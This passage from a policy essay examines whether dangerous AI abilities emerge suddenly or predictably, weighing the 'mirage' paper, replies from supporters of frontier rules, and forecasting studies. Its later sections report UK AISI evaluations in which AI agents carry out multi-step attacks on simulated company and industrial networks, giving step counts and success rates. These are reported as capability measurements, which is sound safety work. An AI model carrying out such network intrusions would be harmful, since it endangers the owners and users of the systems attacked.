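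Open models allow a more specific test of the charge, because critics say the laboratories want to suppress them. In July 2026 OpenAI signed an open letter defending open models, along with Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft (Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). The programmer Simon Willison noticed that Anthropic did not sign and published its own response. He was also surprised that the letter defended distillation. Anthropic had an obvious reason to object to that passage, because in February it had accused three Chinese companies of improperly distilling Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to The Batch, some critics had called the accusation itself an attempt to get tighter rules for Chinese competitors. On open models the charge fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, though declining to sign a letter does not amount to asking for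 a ban.

Amodei's November proposals would require companies to assess risks before training a new frontier model, and would require testing by government agencies or by outside organisations that they license. The government could block a release, or even training, if it found the risk unacceptable. He also proposed a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A columnist for the conservative opinion site Hot Air replied in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) that Anthropic had just sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion and that the outside testers would come from organisations with financial and personal ties to the company.

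Legislators can check that last claim and write rules about it by making evaluators disclose who funds them and barring those with a stake in any laboratory. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official who wants governments rather than industry bodies to oversee AI, had already raised the same problem in September, when she asked in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong* who would select the evaluators.

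## How supporters of frontier rules answered the paper

Supporters of early rules had relied partly on sudden jumps in test scores to argue that dangerous abilities may appear without warning. Those who addressed the mirage paper partly defended the jumps and partly made arguments that did not depend on them.

### Conceding the point about metrics

Anderljung and colleagues replied in their white paper the same year. In the main text they write that specific abilities can improve "quite suddenly", and add that this is debated. A note to their chart of apparent jumps cites the mirage paper for a sceptical view. In an appendix on scaling laws, they summarise the finding accurately and reply, "We do not think this analysis comprehensively disproves the emergent capabilities claim."

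Schaeffer and his co-authors had not claimed to disprove it, so this rebuts a stronger claim than they made. The next two reasons are more useful.

One answer was that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter. People care whether a self-driving car crashes and whether the answer to a sum is right. A regulator can still measure gradual progress by counting crashes per million miles, which fall as cars improve, even though each journey either ends in a crash or doesn't. The mirage paper did something similar when it kept exact match and added many more test questions. This works for cars because they drive millions of miles, but nobody can run a million trials of a biological attack.

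The other reason, which is harder to answer, is that a forecaster has to choose a continuous measure beforehand, and different measures give different forecasts, even if one of them would have predicted the all-or-nothing score. Suppose the question is 84 divided by 7, and one model answers 13 while another multiplies by mistake and answers 588. The correct answer is 12, so 13 is much closer. But the model that answered 588 made only one mistake in an otherwise sound calculation, while the other may have guessed. Anderljung and colleagues ask which mistake is "less wrong", and have no rule for deciding.

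They did not go back and revise the policy argument, in which the jumps still serve as evidence.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, discussed the paper at greater length in a 2024 explainer for policymakers. CSET criticised exaggeration on both sides. The television programme *60 Minutes* had told viewers that some AI systems were "teaching themselves skills", which no scientific definition of emergence had ever included. The House Science Committee had written that the mirage paper "debunked" the earlier research, the same phrase Lofgren and Eshoo used against SB 1047.

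CSET accepts that a continuous metric can account for a jump, but points out that researchers devised these metrics only after seeing the jumps. Its example is a RAND Corporation experiment in which teams spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks, some with a language model's help and some without. The models of the time did not seem to help. CSET doubts that anyone could easily find a continuous metric that would predict the scale at which a later model would help. Testers can count the correct digits in a sum, but a plan for an attack has nothing obviously comparable to count.

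The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which summarised the science for governments that May, is the most even-handed of these documents. It reports that some abilities "appear more gradually and predictably" under continuous metrics, and infers that abilities that now seem sudden may prove predictable. It also warns that harmful abilities may emerge unexpectedly, and treats how far ahead anyone can predict them as an open question.

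### Surprise on a smooth curve

Near the end of its explainer, CSET writes that "we can't predict capabilities that we didn't think to measure in the first place". That would be true even if every ability grew smoothly, and it suggests a different argument for rules:

1. Before they train a general-purpose model, developers cannot reliably list the dangerous things it will be able to do.
2. Tests before release can show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one, and users go on finding new abilities afterwards.
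3. As in the original argument, nobody can reliably withdraw a model after an open release or a theft.
4. Some of the abilities that developers miss could do harm too severe to put right afterwards.

Therefore the law should require developers to look for dangerous abilities before release and to keep looking after it.

In the new argument, supporters no longer claim that some abilities jump at a certain scale, or that dangerous ones will arrive the same way. The mirage paper does not count against the rest of the argument, because even if abilities improve smoothly, only people who are plotting that improvement get advance warning.

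The white paper already contained much of the evidence for the second premise. Anderljung and colleagues report that, years after GPT-3's release, a user found a string of characters that made it malfunction. They also quote Dario Amodei as saying that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do. But a string that confuses a chatbot is not a dangerous ability, and neither is the better arithmetic that users got by asking models to reason step by step, so these cases show only that developers overlook some things about their models.

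*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) also describes how smooth progress can surprise people. When a task needs several skills at once, success can rise abruptly while each skill improves smoothly, as it can for an answer with several digits. Someone tracking all the skills would foresee the jump, but they would have to know which skills to track. Anwar and colleagues found only anecdotal evidence that researchers can design measures that improve smoothly before an apparently emergent ability appears.

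If dangerous abilities do grow smoothly, the case for one of the white paper's own proposals becomes stronger. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that safety standards could limit how much compute a developer may use beyond what went into the largest model known to be safe. With smooth growth, a modest increase in compute brings a modest increase in the underlying skills, and testers can check the result before anyone builds a larger model. The limit would be less reliable if abilities jumped at unknown scales, because even a modest increase in compute might then produce a dangerous one.

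### What the argument gives up

Schaeffer's team tested the claim that abilities appear in sudden jumps by rescoring GPT-3's answers, and the jumps disappeared. It is much harder to say what would count against the claim that a model may have a dangerous ability nobody has thought of. Any surprise would confirm it, but a year without surprises would not refute it, because tests cannot prove that an ability is absent.

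Supporters could make the claim that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly testable by asking developers to publish forecasts. Anderljung and colleagues had already recommended that developers predict a new model's abilities before training it, using experiments on smaller versions. If the forecasts included every dangerous ability that testers and users later found, over several generations of models, the claim would be hard to defend.

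Developers who predict a model's abilities badly may expect too much of it as well as too little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release often overstate how useful a model will be in practice.

The argument might also justify rules on almost any technology, since people have found unforeseen and harmful uses for medicines, solvents and ordinary software. Supporters have to distinguish AI by the severity of the possible harm and the difficulty of withdrawing a model, and they need separate evidence for the severity. Anderljung and colleagues narrow the argument by counting an ability as dangerous only if it adds significant marginal risk, a standard also used in the debate over open models. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend the same standard to legislators in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.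 Evidence that people predict AI badly cannot show marginal risk, which requires tests of how much models help people with biology or hacking. Anderljung and colleagues also worry about "regulatory creep", in which officials define dangerous abilities ever more broadly.

Supporters lose most by giving up the link between surprising abilities and scale. Jumps in ability at particular scales would be a reason to watch the largest models, but if surprises come from new prompts, fine-tuning and tools, they can occur in small models too. Supporters can still defend a compute threshold as an easy-to-apply filter, but that defence has nothing to do with surprise.

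Another definition in the white paper fits the new argument better. Regulators would identify the most capable models already shown not to have dangerous abilities, and the rules would cover only models likely to be more capable than those. A developer's duties would then depend on how far its model went beyond what people had already tested. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a new model trained with less compute might still be riskier because it uses a better algorithm, and that regulators might need sensitive commercial information to tell. The contributors disagreed about how to define a frontier model, and they included Hooker, who criticized fixed thresholds a year later.

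### Where supporters overstated emergence

After 2023 some supporters still wrote about jumps in ability as if no one had disputed them. The *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists to rank research priorities in AI reliability and security, describes emergence as a phenomenon in which abilities such as multi-step reasoning "arise unexpectedly with scaling", and cites Wei and colleagues. The mirage paper had been out for two years by then, so the claim should at least have been hedged. The specialists ranked research on forecasting emergence as the most promising area, which makes sense only if they thought better forecasts were possible.

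The international reports became less careful over time in explaining how metrics affect apparent emergence. The interim report explained that the choice of metric can make an ability look sudden. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), treated the dispute mainly as one over how to define emergence, though it noted that abilities do not always appear suddenly and that researchers had made some progress in predicting them. The 2026 edition said that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the leaps are, but its passage on emergent capabilities left out the explanation about metrics.

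The reports changed their explanation of one example. In 2024 and 2025 they said that language models at a certain scale had gained the ability to add large numbers accurately when prompted to work step by step. The 2026 report said that models made the jump when people prompted them to work step by step, "rather than gradually improving at this as models scaled". This shows that people can unlock an ability after training, which supports the argument that does not depend on jumps with scale. But the report uses the example to illustrate "emergent capabilities", then warns that it is hard to anticipate when AI systems will "suddenly acquire strategically relevant cognitive abilities", and an improvement in addition from a better prompt is weak evidence for that warning.

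Bommasani and colleagues wrote their report for Governor Newsom, who requested it the month he vetoed SB 1047. They take no position on particular bills but argue for more transparency and independent testing. In their introduction, they quote Bengio and colleagues' warning that waiting for evidence could be dangerous if "sudden leaps in AI capabilities" occur, and they say that companies' own reports reveal "concerning capability jumps", without addressing the mirage debate.

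The evidence they give for those jumps shows rapid growth that companies were watching, rather than sudden jumps. In early 2025 Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and thought that revisions within a few months might reach the critical level. Both companies were announcing that a danger was getting closer. A move from one risk category to the next will also look like a jump even if the ability grew smoothly, for the same reason that exact-match scoring makes gains in arithmetic look sudden.

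Supporters' case for frontier rules does not depend on AI abilities appearing suddenly. Bommasani and colleagues mainly argue that evidence about the risks is thin and that good laws would produce more of it. The 2026 international report describes the problem without mentioning leaps. It says that AI abilities change quickly and that evidence about their effects takes time to collect.

Bommasani and colleagues also argue that policymakers need not wait for harm, since nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause great damage. But that prediction relies on well-understood physics, and the argument from surprise assumes that nobody has a comparable theory of what AI models will do. Supporters can use both arguments if they make clear that they are predicting the kind of harm and are uncertain about which model will make it possible.

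### Emergence in biosecurity policy

Alex John London, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University and a member of the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, thinks that loose talk of emergence can itself be dangerous. He makes the argument in an essay in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024). "Emergent" can mean that people find something hard to predict or that something new has come into existence, and "ability" can mean a task that a system performs or an internal capacity that lets it perform the task. This gives four claims:

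| | Ability as a task | Ability as an internal capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergent as hard to predict** | Nobody knows how well a larger model will do on new tasks. | Nobody knows whether a larger model will develop surprising new capacities. |
| **Emergent as newly existing** | Predicting the next word turns out to be useful for far more tasks than people expected. | At some scale, models develop new capacities, such as the ability to reason and plan. |

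London regards the claims about tasks as fairly ordinary, but the claims about internal capacities could change how governments think about weapons. If officials believe that AI might invent pathogens nobody has imagined, they cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. London says that people in this position tend to stop weighing harms by their likelihood and try to prevent the worst outcome, however unlikely it is. States might conclude that efforts to stop the spread of biological weapons are hopeless, or restrict AI research in ways that violate people's rights.

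He cites the mirage paper alongside studies in which models' success at planning problems collapsed when researchers renamed the objects but left the problems otherwise unchanged. He calls the findings similar, which goes too far. The planning studies test whether a model understands a problem's structure, while the mirage paper is about how scores change with model size. A model could gradually develop a real capacity for planning, and its scores would then rise smoothly.

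London was also reassured by studies from early 2024, which found that language models gave people planning biological attacks little more help than the internet did. This part of his argument has held up less well than his analysis of the language. In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. According to the 2026 international report, several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

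London's distinctions still help in judging the argument for frontier rules that does not depend on sudden jumps in ability. That argument rests mostly on the claim that nobody knows how well a larger model will do on new tasks. London treats this as ordinary risk, which governments manage by weighing the size of a harm against its probability. That risk is a reasonable basis for requiring developers to test models and report incidents. Supporters who want to halt development because a model might invent a weapon beyond human imagination are making a claim about the model's internal capacities, and they need evidence of those capacities.

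## Can dangerous abilities be predicted from smaller models?

Experiments can partly settle whether a larger model's performance on a task can be predicted. Researchers can train models of many sizes, set the largest aside, and check whether results from the smaller ones predict how well it does. Ng's case for waiting depends on such predictions being mostly reliable, while Anderljung and colleagues' case for early duties and Hooker's doubts about thresholds depend on their being mostly unreliable.

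Part of the disagreement comes from the word "predictable", which people use for three different claims:

- The curve is smooth in hindsight. Once researchers have scores for every model in a family, they can find a measure on which the scores rise smoothly.
- The curve can be extrapolated. Someone who has only the smaller models can say how well the larger one will do.
- The curve can be extrapolated for dangerous tasks, such as helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

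The mirage paper's experiments address whether improvement looks smooth in hindsight, but readers often took them to support the other two claims as well. A smooth curve can be useless for forecasting. In the earlier ten-token example, someone with only the smallest model and a short test would probably have seen a score of zero and had nothing to extrapolate from.

### Jumps that survive a finer score

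Wei and colleagues had checked the metric explanation in an appendix to their 2022 survey. They rescored the models on three tasks that require a written answer, using every metric that BIG-Bench provides, including BLEU and ROUGE, which give credit for words an answer shares with a reference answer. The jumps in performance remained under every metric. However, three tasks are a small sample, and credit for each word is still coarse if the correct answer is a single number.

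Their measurements of loss are harder to explain away. On three written tasks, the loss of Google's LaMDA models had an "elbow", a point where it began to fall faster, at about the model size where the ordinary score began to rise sharply. Wei stressed this in his 2023 reply to the critics of emergence, using a task in which models convert phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. The formula p^L explains how a smooth fall in loss can produce a late rise in the score, but it can't explain an elbow in the loss itself.

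Wei also pointed to tasks on which models get worse over several increases in size and then suddenly improve, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would forecast a further decline. He doubted that a different metric or chart would make such a curve look smooth or predictable.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, is a more systematic challenge. The researchers trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions and plotted the scores against each model's average loss on its training text rather than against model size.

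On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 11 percent on the correct token. Scores then rose as the loss fell further.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability a model gave to the correct option began to rise at the same threshold. The Brier score, which the mirage paper had used to make jumps disappear, improved earlier, but they argue that the early improvement didn't reflect knowledge.

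On a multiple-choice exam with four options, two models can get very different Brier scores even if neither model's answers depend on the questions. If the right answers are spread evenly over the options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each option 25 percent has 0.75, where lower is better. The difference between these scores doesn't reflect any difference in ability, and only a score below 0.75 on such an exam is evidence of ability.

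They made the same argument about the four BIG-Bench tasks on which the mirage paper had rescored LaMDA. They suspect that the paper divided each Brier score by the number of options. If so, guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.16 on the four tasks, and only the largest model did better. The smooth curves would then mostly reflect small models learning to spread their guesses across the options. The objection is serious, but it depends on a guess about how another team calculated its figures.

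Past the threshold of 2.2, scores in Du and colleagues' charts climb gradually, so their result gives little support to the idea that abilities appear all at once. It gives considerable support to the idea that nobody can predict them, because a forecaster has no sign before the threshold of where the climb will begin.

In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models on multiple-choice tasks with reported jumps, using a continuous score based only on the correct option's share of the probability. The jump disappeared on a set of questions in Persian but remained on arithmetic and on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 exam questions in 57 subjects. In hindsight, then, improvement is smooth on some tasks and apparently not on others, which is consistent with the mirage paper's claim about "some" reported abilities.

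A smooth score also has to track the score people care about. GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly when measured by token edit distance, but that measure can improve for reasons that have little to do with getting sums right. If the correct sum is 7,559, a model that adds only the leading digits and fills in zeros will answer 7,000 and earn credit for one correct digit, but it may still be far from learning to carry. Wei wrote in 2023 that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores, and he considered the question open.

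### How wrong answers break the link

The three researchers who wrote the mirage paper returned to the subject with six colleagues in June 2024. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues) starts from the observation that researchers can forecast a model's training loss well but its performance on particular tasks badly. The team wanted to find out where the predictability is lost.

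They used five families of openly available models, with up to 13 billion parameters, and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For several families they had copies of the same model saved at different points in training, which gave them many levels of compute to compare. For each question, they measured how closely the model's score followed the compute used to train it. They repeated the measurement at each step of the calculation that turns a model's raw probabilities into a mark:

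1. Take the model's log-probability for the correct answer, which is its loss with the sign reversed.
2. Convert this into an ordinary probability, measured against everything the model could have written.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the options on offer, which gives the correct option's share.
4. Mark the answer right if the correct option has the largest share, or work out a Brier score from the shares.

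Their main example is ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. When the researchers scored models by log-probability, about 90 percent of the questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75, where 1 would mean that the score always rose with compute. Converting to an ordinary probability did not change how the models ranked. But when the researchers divided that probability by the total for all the answer options, only about 40 percent of the questions still had a correlation above 0.75. Correlations were no higher with the Brier score, and they were lower still when answers were marked right or wrong. Across benchmarks and model families, the scoring methods ranked in this order in at least 82 percent of comparisons.

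Most of the damage therefore happens when the wrong options enter the calculation. The mirage paper's formula deals only with the probability of the correct answer, but a multiple-choice mark also depends on how much probability the model gives to each of the others. Here is an invented question with four options:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.02 | 0.10 |
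| Probability of the most tempting wrong option | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Probability of each of the other two | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Loss on the correct option | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Correct option's share of the four | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Mark | Right | Wrong |

The larger model gives the correct option five times as much probability, so its loss is much lower. But it has also learned to give one wrong option a high probability, and it gets the question wrong. Its Brier score is worse too, because that score is calculated from the same probabilities. A forecaster who had predicted the larger model's loss perfectly could not have known this without also predicting how much probability it would give the wrong option.

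Wei and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2022. On three multiple-choice tasks, the loss on both the right and wrong options fell as models grew, and the two losses diverged only at about the scale where accuracy rose sharply.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such accidents don't cancel out over thousands of questions. If a model moves probability from one wrong option to another, the effect on its score depends on whether either option was close to beating the correct one, so gains on some questions need not offset losses on others. The average probability that a model gives to wrong options is also a poor guide to the probability of any single option on any single question.

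Schaeffer and colleagues found a possible way to predict abilities from smaller models. The probability that models assign to wrong options usually rises with compute too, so researchers might be able to fit a separate curve to each wrong option on each question. But for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They left open whether anyone could extrapolate such curves accurately.

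The study is limited to multiple-choice questions scored by comparing probabilities, and doesn't cover answers that a model writes out. It also measures correlations in data from existing models. It explains why forecasts might fail, but Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they did no backtesting, in which a researcher hides the larger models' scores and tries to forecast them from the smaller models.

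### What the 2024 result means for the mirage paper

The same people reached both results, so the second did not come from defenders of emergence. The three retracted nothing, and in 2024 they still wrote that unpredictable changes can be artefacts of a researcher's choice of metric or of too small a test. Their data also support the starting point of the 2023 argument, since the probability of the correct answer closely tracked compute.

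The 2023 mirage paper recommended continuous metrics to anyone who wanted to forecast how models would improve. But the 2024 paper reported that continuous metrics such as the Brier score were not enough to make performance on multiple-choice tests predictable. This seems to weaken the optimistic remarks about predicting new abilities that Schaeffer and Koyejo made to the press between the two papers.

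The two main uses of the mirage paper against SB 1047 were Lofgren and Eshoo's letter, which came about two months after the 2024 paper, and Ng's, which came about three months after it. Neither letter mentions the 2024 paper. Schaeffer's work supports the claim that jumps can come from scoring, but an opponent who cites him for the claim that specific abilities can be forecast has to ignore his later work.

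Supporters of frontier AI rules can also misread the 2024 paper as evidence that abilities appear suddenly. Scores on individual questions can fluctuate as models grow without the overall score ever jumping, and fluctuations can be just as hard to forecast as a jump.

### Forecasts made from smaller models

Forecasts have been better at predicting average performance than performance on particular tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues summarise work by two other groups, led by David Owen and Samir Gadre, who both found that overall performance across many benchmarks follows compute fairly predictably, while performance on single tasks is noisy. Predicting the average helps a company decide whether a larger model is worth the money, but it helps a regulator less, because an average over dozens of tasks can rise as expected while one dangerous ability departs from the trend.

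Owen, Gadre and Du's teams also agree that nobody can reliably forecast performance on a task while every available model still scores at chance. Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all 28 stayed close to guessing on the two exams and the two sets of word problems. A forecaster who had only those models would have had no reason to expect progress. But when the team trained three other models on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, those models' scores on the same questions rose.

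In the same study, models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters performed about equally well when they had the same loss. A developer could therefore train a small model for much longer than usual to preview the abilities of a larger one. This works only if both models share a training recipe, because loss figures from different collections of text aren't comparable. Du and colleagues also warned that earlier trends may not continue in larger models.

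The claim that a model's size doesn't help predict its ability is therefore wrong, at least for models that one developer trains in the same way. More parameters and more data both lower the loss, and the loss predicted performance on most of the tasks. Size is a much worse guide across developers. Wei and colleagues listed 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better than chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA, with more than twice as many parameters, did not. They suspected that better training data was one reason.

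The type of task does not help much with prediction either. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand, according to whether performance had jumped, risen smoothly or stayed flat. Arithmetic had a fairly low share of jumps, although they had expected arithmetic and reasoning to jump most often. Analogies, truthfulness and social reasoning were among the categories with the highest shares. The researchers found no clear trend that a forecaster could use to choose which tasks to watch.

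More extensive testing can detect a low success rate in a model that had scored zero. The mirage paper used more questions, and a group led by Shengding Hu measured success rates too low for ordinary tests to detect. Hu's method shows gradual improvement where exact scoring had shown a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues note that it takes a lot of computation and requires answers that can be verified. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 tries, a tester needs about 30,000 tries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

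Wu and Lo tried to predict a jump in performance from smaller models that had not yet shown it. They sorted questions by how well the smaller models did on them. As models grew, they got worse on the hard questions before getting better, while on the easy ones they improved, got worse, and then improved for good. These patterns roughly cancelled out, so the overall score looked flat.

One of the hard questions is which way heat *doesn't* flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, small models gave a probability of 29 percent to the answer that would have been right without the word "doesn't", and 18 percent to the correct one. Wu and Lo think models learn to answer the simpler question before they learn to notice the negation, so they do worse for a while.

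They then fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models from below the jump, and averaged the two to forecast how the larger models would perform. On three tasks, including MMLU, this forecast matched the real jump better than the S-shaped curve that other researchers usually fit.

This is the most encouraging result for predicting jumps, but it relied on hindsight. Wu and Lo used the full set of results to locate each jump before deciding which models counted as smaller. They also chose the shapes of their curves to fit the patterns they had observed. A real forecaster would not know that a jump was coming or where it would occur.

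Some of the opposite patterns could also come from the sorting. If small models share the same arbitrary leanings, the questions they guess right by luck will end up in the easy group and those they guess wrong by bad luck in the hard group. Accuracy on both groups will then move back towards the average as larger models lose those leanings.

These studies therefore give some support to extrapolating averages and performance on tasks where smaller models have already started to succeed. They contain no successful forecast made without hindsight for tasks where smaller models still fail. Wei noted in 2023 that researchers had predicted GPT-4's loss on some tests from models trained with a thousandth of its compute, but that other behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half the compute.

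### Reasoning and other training after the main run

The mirage paper compared models of different sizes. Du et al. and Schaeffer et al. also tested models without the further training that developers add before release. That training now accounts for much of what a model can do.

Fine-tuning breaks the link between loss and ability that makes forecasts possible. Du and colleagues list it among their limitations, because training a model to follow instructions can raise its scores on MMLU and on word problems without the lower loss that their curves would require. Wei and colleagues describe a model with only 1.3 billion parameters that OpenAI trained with human feedback. Human raters preferred its answers to those of much larger models, an improvement that a chart of ability against size does not account for.

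The benefits of such methods can depend on scale. In the 2022 survey, asking LaMDA to reason step by step worked better than asking for the answer directly only once the model's training had taken about 10^23 operations. Training models to follow instructions worsened the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and helped only at about 100 billion. A developer who tried either method on small models would have concluded that it didn't work. Other researchers soon trained a model with 11 billion parameters to follow instructions by using a different design, so these thresholds can change too.

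Reasoning models raise a similar difficulty, because further training can raise a model's score without changing its size. Suppose a model gets each of ten steps right 90 percent of the time, so that it completes about 35 percent of problems. If it learns to correct half its mistakes, it will get 95 percent of the steps right and complete about 60 percent of problems. Even a perfect curve of score against size would not have predicted this improvement.

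Progress from reasoning training might still be smooth. Developers could plot scores against the amount of that training, as they did for the main run, and perhaps extrapolate. But the 2023 data cannot show whether that would work. Until somebody shows that it does, a forecast based only on size will probably be too low, because it leaves out improvements that developers make later.

### Extrapolating to dangerous tasks

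None of these researchers tried to forecast a dangerous ability. The closest they came was probably the computer security section of MMLU, one of the 57 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues analysed separately. As with the science questions, the link to compute weakened once the wrong options were included. The section consists of exam questions, and answering them is very different from breaking into a network.

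The models were also much smaller than those the laws cover. By Schaeffer and colleagues' approximation, the largest training run in their study took about 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the American threshold of 10^26. Du and colleagues' largest took about 5 × 10^23. Neither team tested the assumption that the curves or thresholds from these studies carry over to a model trained with 10^26 operations.

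The evidence does not support the claim that people can forecast dangerous abilities from smaller models, but it doesn't show that they never will. The successful forecasts suggest that forecasting them would require smaller models that already sometimes succeed, an easy way to check answers, and a training recipe that stays the same from one model to the next.

Cyberattacks meet some of these conditions. A tester can let a model attack a practice system thousands of times, and a program can check automatically whether each attempt worked. Even a very low success rate would then be measurable and might show a trend. But companies change the training recipe with almost every model, so the condition that it stay the same is rarely met.

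Abilities related to biological weapons are much harder to predict, because testers can't run the trials and, as CSET pointed out, can't easily score a plan. They could ask multiple-choice questions about virology, which are easy to mark, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that on this kind of test even a continuous score loses much of its connection to compute.

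## Does gradual improvement give enough warning?

Ng expected gradual growth to leave "plenty of time" to spot a danger, but he gave no rate of growth, which people would need to estimate how long they had to act on a warning.

The amount of warning needed depends on who has to respond. A company can withhold a model within a day, but almost two years passed between Wiener introducing SB 1047 and SB 53 taking effect. Legislators who wait for evidence of danger therefore need it about two years before the harm occurs.

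### The same curve at different speeds

Suppose an attack needs 32 steps and the first failure ends the attempt. If a model has the same chance of success at every step and the steps are independent, its chance of finishing is the chance per step raised to the 32nd power. This is the mirage paper's formula with steps in place of tokens.

| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Attempts that finish all 32 |
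|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 3 percent |
| 0.95 | 15.3 | 19 percent |
| 0.98 | 23.3 | 52 percent |

From the top row to the bottom row, the model's error rate per step falls from 10 percent to 2 percent, and the attack goes from rarely succeeding to succeeding more often than not. Someone who counts completed steps can see the improvement as it happens.

But the table contains no dates. Suppose the error rate halves with each tenfold increase in size, as the loss did in the earlier example. A model must then be about 200 times larger to cut its error rate from 10 percent to 2 percent. If companies double the size of their largest models every year, reaching that size takes between seven and eight years. If they make them ten times larger every year, it takes a little over two. A chart of performance against size looks the same in both cases.

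Improvements that don't need a larger model, such as reasoning training, shorten the time further.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has run something close to this experiment. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from the first look around to control of the whole network. Its estimates of how long a human expert would need range from 14 to 20 hours. The models have a token budget, which limits how much text they can process.

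AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the oldest, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 1.7 steps on average, and the newest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. With up to 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but never finished, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10.

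A record of finished attacks alone would have shown only zeros until April, even though the number of completed steps had been rising for eighteen months. This fits what one would expect from the mirage paper, and it supports Ng's claim that dangerous abilities appear in a weaker form first.

The step counts were a poor guide to timing, though. A straight line through the averages of 1.7 and 9.8 reaches 32 after about four more years. If the average keeps growing by the same percentage each month, it reaches 32 in about one year. Mythos Preview finished the attack about two months after Opus 4.6 came out, with ten times the token budget used for those averages. Both estimates were too late partly because a model can finish some attempts before its average reaches 32. In the table above, a model that averages 15 steps finishes one attempt in five.

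The real results only roughly match the table. A model that averages 16 steps should finish about two attempts in ten, but Opus 4.6 finished none. A model that averages 22 should finish four or five, but Mythos Preview finished three. With only ten attempts, luck could explain the difference. Real steps also vary in difficulty, and models can retry them. A model that always gets stuck at one hard step can have a fairly high average but never finish until it learns that step.

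There was less warning on the institute's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, an industrial control system where the attack has only seven steps. The most recent models in the institute's paper averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never got past three. In April Mythos Preview could not complete the attack, but by May the newer checkpoint had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. In about three months, models went from completing less than a quarter of the attack on average to completing all of it in some attempts.

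The change from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 on The Last Ones is weaker evidence of rapid progress than it looks, because a model that succeeds 45 percent of the time would finish three or fewer of ten attempts in about a quarter of such tests and six or more in another quarter. Both networks lacked defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Finishing the attack shows that a model can take over a small, weakly protected network once it has access.

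### Trends that kept speeding up

AISI also gives models shorter hacking tasks and has estimated how long each would take a human expert. It uses the results to calculate a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend implied. In May AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

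Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings, which would give anyone planning a response more than three years at the November rate but just under two at the February rate. About six months after Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of the institute's tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking at the time, so the comparison probably exaggerates the speed of progress, but both forecasts were still far too slow.

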